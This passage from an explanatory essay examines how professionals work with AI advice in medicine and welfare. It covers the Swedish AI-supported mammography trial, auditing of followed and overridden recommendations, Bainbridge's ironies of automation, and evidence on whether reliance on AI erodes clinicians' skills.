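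Training can provide more balanced feedback, because an instructor knows the right answer to every case. The trial with doctors who had taken a 20-hour course suggests that general instruction about AI is probably not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, recommends giving students a case with an AI's list of diagnoses and asking them to find the mistakes. Some of the diagnoses should be plausible but inconsistent with how the body works.

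An organisation could do the same with experienced staff by occasionally planting wrong advice and seeing who notices, provided someone corrects any wrong decision before it affects anyone. This takes time, and staff who meet many planted errors may start rejecting good advice, so the exercises should also include plenty of correct advice and score people on accepting it.

### Dividing the cases

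In all the arrangements so far, a person and an AI both consider every case. That takes time, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it was usually better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases. In 700 routine ones, the AI is right 98% of the time and the doctor 94%. In the other 300, which are unusual, the AI is right 70% of the time and the doctor 85%. Alone, the AI would get 896 cases right and the doctor 913. If the AI handled the routine cases and the doctor the unusual ones, they would get 941 right. Joint judgement is worth the extra time mainly when neither is clearly better and they tend to make different mistakes.

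The clinic has to sort the cases before anyone knows the answers, and the AI's own score can sometimes do this. The Swedish trial, which covered nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, tested a cautious version of this approach. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were supposed to leave the marks hidden until the end of their reading.

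The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
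| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding more cancers at screening is not a benefit if they would never have caused harm, so the last row, which shows cancers that appeared between screenings, also matters. These were 12% less common with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

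At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. Radiologists also decided whom to recall. The software gave a special flag to the mammograms with the highest scores, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of them. If they had followed every flag, they would have recalled many more women, most of them probably healthy.

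The trial deliberately used anchoring. Radiologists could see the score before they read the mammogram, because the researchers wanted them to be more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was not. Hiding the marks made them search the image for themselves first. The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Other screening programmes have kept the opinions more separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists could not see the AI's result, and mammograms with a high enough AI score went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists, a smaller gain than in their own trial. The software differed too, so the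 larger gain in their trial doesn't prove that showing radiologists the score works better.

When AI scores determine how work is divided, the cut-off needs rechecking after each software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system. The old version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one to 94%. A clinic that keeps its old cut-off after such an update may unintentionally change which patients get a second reader.

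Dividing cases mostly fits the tool model, because a fixed rule based on the score determines who handles each case. The cases reserved for joint judgement can still follow the colleague model. A welfare agency would have less freedom than the clinic in the example, because European and British law restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It could instead copy the Swedish approach and use the score to decide how many people review each case.

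### Auditing followed and overridden advice

Individual professionals are badly placed to notice that a system has deteriorated. In the heart recordings experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should watch for this deterioration, because they can compare results across many patients.

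Monitoring should start before the advice affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that researchers tested on 115,973 old mammograms from the British health service. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold.

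An organisation can audit a sample of the decisions its staff make with the advice. Suppose an office receives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations in a quarter, follows 900 and overrides 100. Experienced reviewers then judge a random sample from each group without seeing the advice or the original decision.

| | All cases | Cases audited | Advice wrong in the audit | Estimated wrong advice in all cases |
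|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the advice | 900 | 100 | 6 | 54 |
| Staff overrode the advice | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The advice was wrong in an estimated 114 cases, so following it every time would have given 886 correct decisions. Staff caught 60 of the 114 errors, missed 54, and rejected 40 correct recommendations. They ended with 906 correct decisions, so their overrides helped a little. If the office had audited only the overrides, it would not have found the 54 errors that staff missed.

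These estimates are rough because six errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 12%. An office would need larger samples or several quarters of data before changing its rules. It also needs to do the calculations separately for the two groups, as in the table, because it audited half of the overrides but only a ninth of the other cases.

Now suppose the software deteriorates in the next quarter. Staff still override 100 recommendations and are right in 60 of those cases, but the audit finds 15 errors among the 100 followed cases instead of six. That implies 135 uncaught errors, and correct decisions fall to 825. A manager with a target override rate of 10% would see that the office had met it in both quarters and conclude that nothing had changed.

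The audit is harder when nobody can establish the right answer. Reviewers of child protection reports can judge only whether a decision was reasonable given what staff knew, and they may share the staff's blind spots. Later outcomes can help, but they take time to emerge. The Swedish trial had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

The same audit works for the colleague model if staff have recorded their first answers. Most Allegheny scores come without a recommendation, so screeners usually have nothing to override. But if a screener had written down "close" before opening the score and then decided to investigate, a reviewer could at least see that she had changed her mind and judge whether she was right to.

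## Does relying on advice erode the skill needed to question it?

A screener who writes down "close" before opening the score also gets some practice at judging families by herself. Professionals who read the advice first, or who hand their routine cases to an AI, get less of this practice and may become worse over time at noticing when the advice is wrong. Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, so it matters whether people who work with AI can still gain and keep that experience.

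### The ironies of automation

This worry predates AI advice, and Bainbridge described it in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches but has to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely, but the operator has hardly practised. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often.

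The first operators of an automated plant can still use the skills they learned by running it by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

Monitoring the computer is also hard. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the person checking it has no obvious way to tell which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and Green criticizes human oversight on the same grounds.

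In the earlier clinic example, the AI took 700 routine cases, the doctor took 300 unusual ones, and together they got 941 right. That total depends on the doctor continuing to get 85% of the unusual cases right. If she needs routine cases to maintain her skill, and her accuracy on unusual cases falls to 70% without them, the total drops to 896, which the AI could have achieved by itself.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

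People can do worse without an aid for different reasons. An experienced doctor may lose a skill, while a trainee may never acquire it. Either may also have the skill but make less effort because they are used to having help. Retraining might restore a lost skill, but it won't do much for someone who isn't trying as hard.

Effort can fall within minutes of using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to adults in the United States. In their second experiment, which analysed 585 people, everyone solved three easy problems alone and then worked through 11 more. During those 11, about half the people could ask GPT-5, which had the answers. Everyone then attempted three final problems without AI. The people who had been able to use GPT-5 solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

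The drop came mainly from the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although the groups had done about equally well on the first three problems.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The participants who sought answers got less practice than the others. They also skipped more of the final problems, which suggests that they were less willing to try. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, and a doctor treating a patient might well try harder.

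### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the software was on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

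In the three months before they got the software, these doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months or so afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they took. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since rates fell most at the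 two centres where they had been highest.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before they had it. If the software helps at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or that the doctors were working under worse conditions. Budzyń and colleagues have a different explanation, which also fits the figures. They suspect that AI use had weakened the doctors' unaided work, so that trials comparing AI days with non-AI days make the software look more useful than it is.

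If AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such systems become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without them, which is closer to making less effort than to forgetting how to do the task.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of similar software. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so only the changes along each row can be compared between the studies.

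| Examinations in which the doctor found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But this doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. The software also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. And the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced doctors' results are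 compatible with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%.

A longer and more reassuring study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, examined a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The doctors worked both with and without the software, and their unaided detection rate did not decline.

However, the rate may be a poor measure of the skill that matters most. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients. They suggest the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether a doctor saw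 them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. They also say the studies of deskilling vary too much for a definite conclusion.

### Novices who learned with AI

None of this answers Bainbridge's question about the next generation. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital, who had little or no experience of diagnosing lung cancer from scans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

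All the students attended a one-hour lecture and then watched a 25-minute recorded workshop about real patients. For half of them, the workshop scans showed an AI's outlines, measurements and estimated chance of cancer, and the lecturer explained each annotation. The students then judged whether growths in 30 patients were cancerous. Half of each group could see the AI's annotations during this test. The correct answers came from surgical tissue samples or three years of follow-up.

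Students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, gaining that many points if they were right and losing that many if they were wrong, so scores could range from −300 to 300. Among students who took the test without AI, those who had trained with it scored about 22 points higher than those who had not. For students with ordinary training, having AI during the test added about 60 points, but this gain measures their performance with the tool rather than what they had learned. Students who had AI in both training and testing scored highest. Results were much the same for simple accuracy.

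AI therefore doesn't have to stop people learning. Unlike the people solving fractions, the students had an expert to explain the AI's output and couldn't ask the AI for answers. But a single workshop can't show what happens to someone who works with AI throughout a career.

Training with the AI also seems to have made students more likely to accept its correct diagnoses, without making them better or worse at catching its mistakes. Students who had trained with the AI rejected its correct diagnoses 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who hadn't. Both groups rejected its wrong diagnoses about two-thirds of the time.

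There is also some evidence from trainees in real clinics. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that Polish trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

### When two people make the same mistakes

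In the lung cancer experiment, students who had AI only in training or only during the test missed more cancers, which the overall scores don't show. When they did diagnose cancer, they were right more often. Only students who had AI at both stages improved on both measures.

A hospital can normally catch a missed cancer by asking a second doctor, because the second doctor makes different mistakes. If two doctors each miss ten of 100 cancers, and their misses are unrelated, on average they will both miss only one, so the second doctor will catch nine of the first doctor's ten misses. If both doctors then learn from the same AI, each might miss only eight cancers, but six of those might be the same ones. The pair would then miss six cancers instead of one, even though each doctor had become more accurate.

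The students' extra misses don't prove that their mistakes became more alike, because two people can each miss more cancers without missing the same ones. The students who had AI during the test were also far from copying all its mistakes. But a hospital would not notice such a change if it compared only individual accuracy before and after changing its training. It would have to count how often two doctors get the same case wrong.

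### Is the skill worth keeping?

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". When software reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. A doctor might spend less effort on scanning each image for growths and more on making sure the camera reaches the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with the changes that followed the arrival of calculators and autopilots. They argue that the change becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

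Outages alone are a fairly weak reason to preserve a skill. Suppose 3,000 patients with adenomas visit a clinic in a year, and the AI is out of service for 30 of them. Doctors who had kept up their skill would find adenomas in 21 of these 30 patients, while doctors who were out of practice would find them in 15, missing six more. A clinic could avoid most of these extra misses by postponing examinations until the AI was working again, but a hospital can't postpone emergencies.

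Checking the AI is a much stronger reason to keep doctors in practice. Suppose the AI misses the adenomas in 20% of the other 2,970 patients, or 594 people. If practised doctors would catch half of these and unpractised ones a quarter, the loss of skill would leave adenomas undetected in about 150 more patients. If the AI misses only 1%, that number falls to about seven. The case for keeping every doctor in practice therefore weakens as the AI improves, provided that it stays good. If it deteriorated without anyone noticing, it would miss more adenomas, and doctors would be less able to catch them.

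Professionals will also need their own skill for longer in unusual cases than in routine ones. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* finds that AI has smaller or inconsistent benefits for sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks could miss these lesions in particular.

People can sometimes check a system's advice without being able to outperform it. Bainbridge thought an operator could at best judge whether a computer's decisions were acceptable, without following each step. A doctor who knows the work well enough to recognise an absurd result can reject a dose ten times too high, even if the software usually chooses doses better than she does. Subtle errors are harder to spot and may come to light only in an audit like the one described earlier.

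### Ways to preserve it

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well staff perform with and without it. There is little direct evidence that periods without AI are enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated, but their detection rate did not fall over three years. Switching the AI off also deprives some patients of any benefit it offers, which is a reason to practise on old cases whose answers are known.

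The colleague model gives professionals some practice because they must do the whole task each time and record a judgement before seeing the advice. They may still put less effort into that judgement if they know that advice is coming.

How people get help may matter as much as how often they get it. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them did less harm. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed data on 52,000 people on an online chess platform. AI feedback on failures improved later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. Yet people were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. A hospital might therefore do better to send doctors the AI's analysis of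 cases they got wrong than to let them choose which cases to review.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

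Some operators wanted to practice manual control more than their employers wanted them to. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest spending on training. An agency that buys reliable software partly to save on training should still budget for it.
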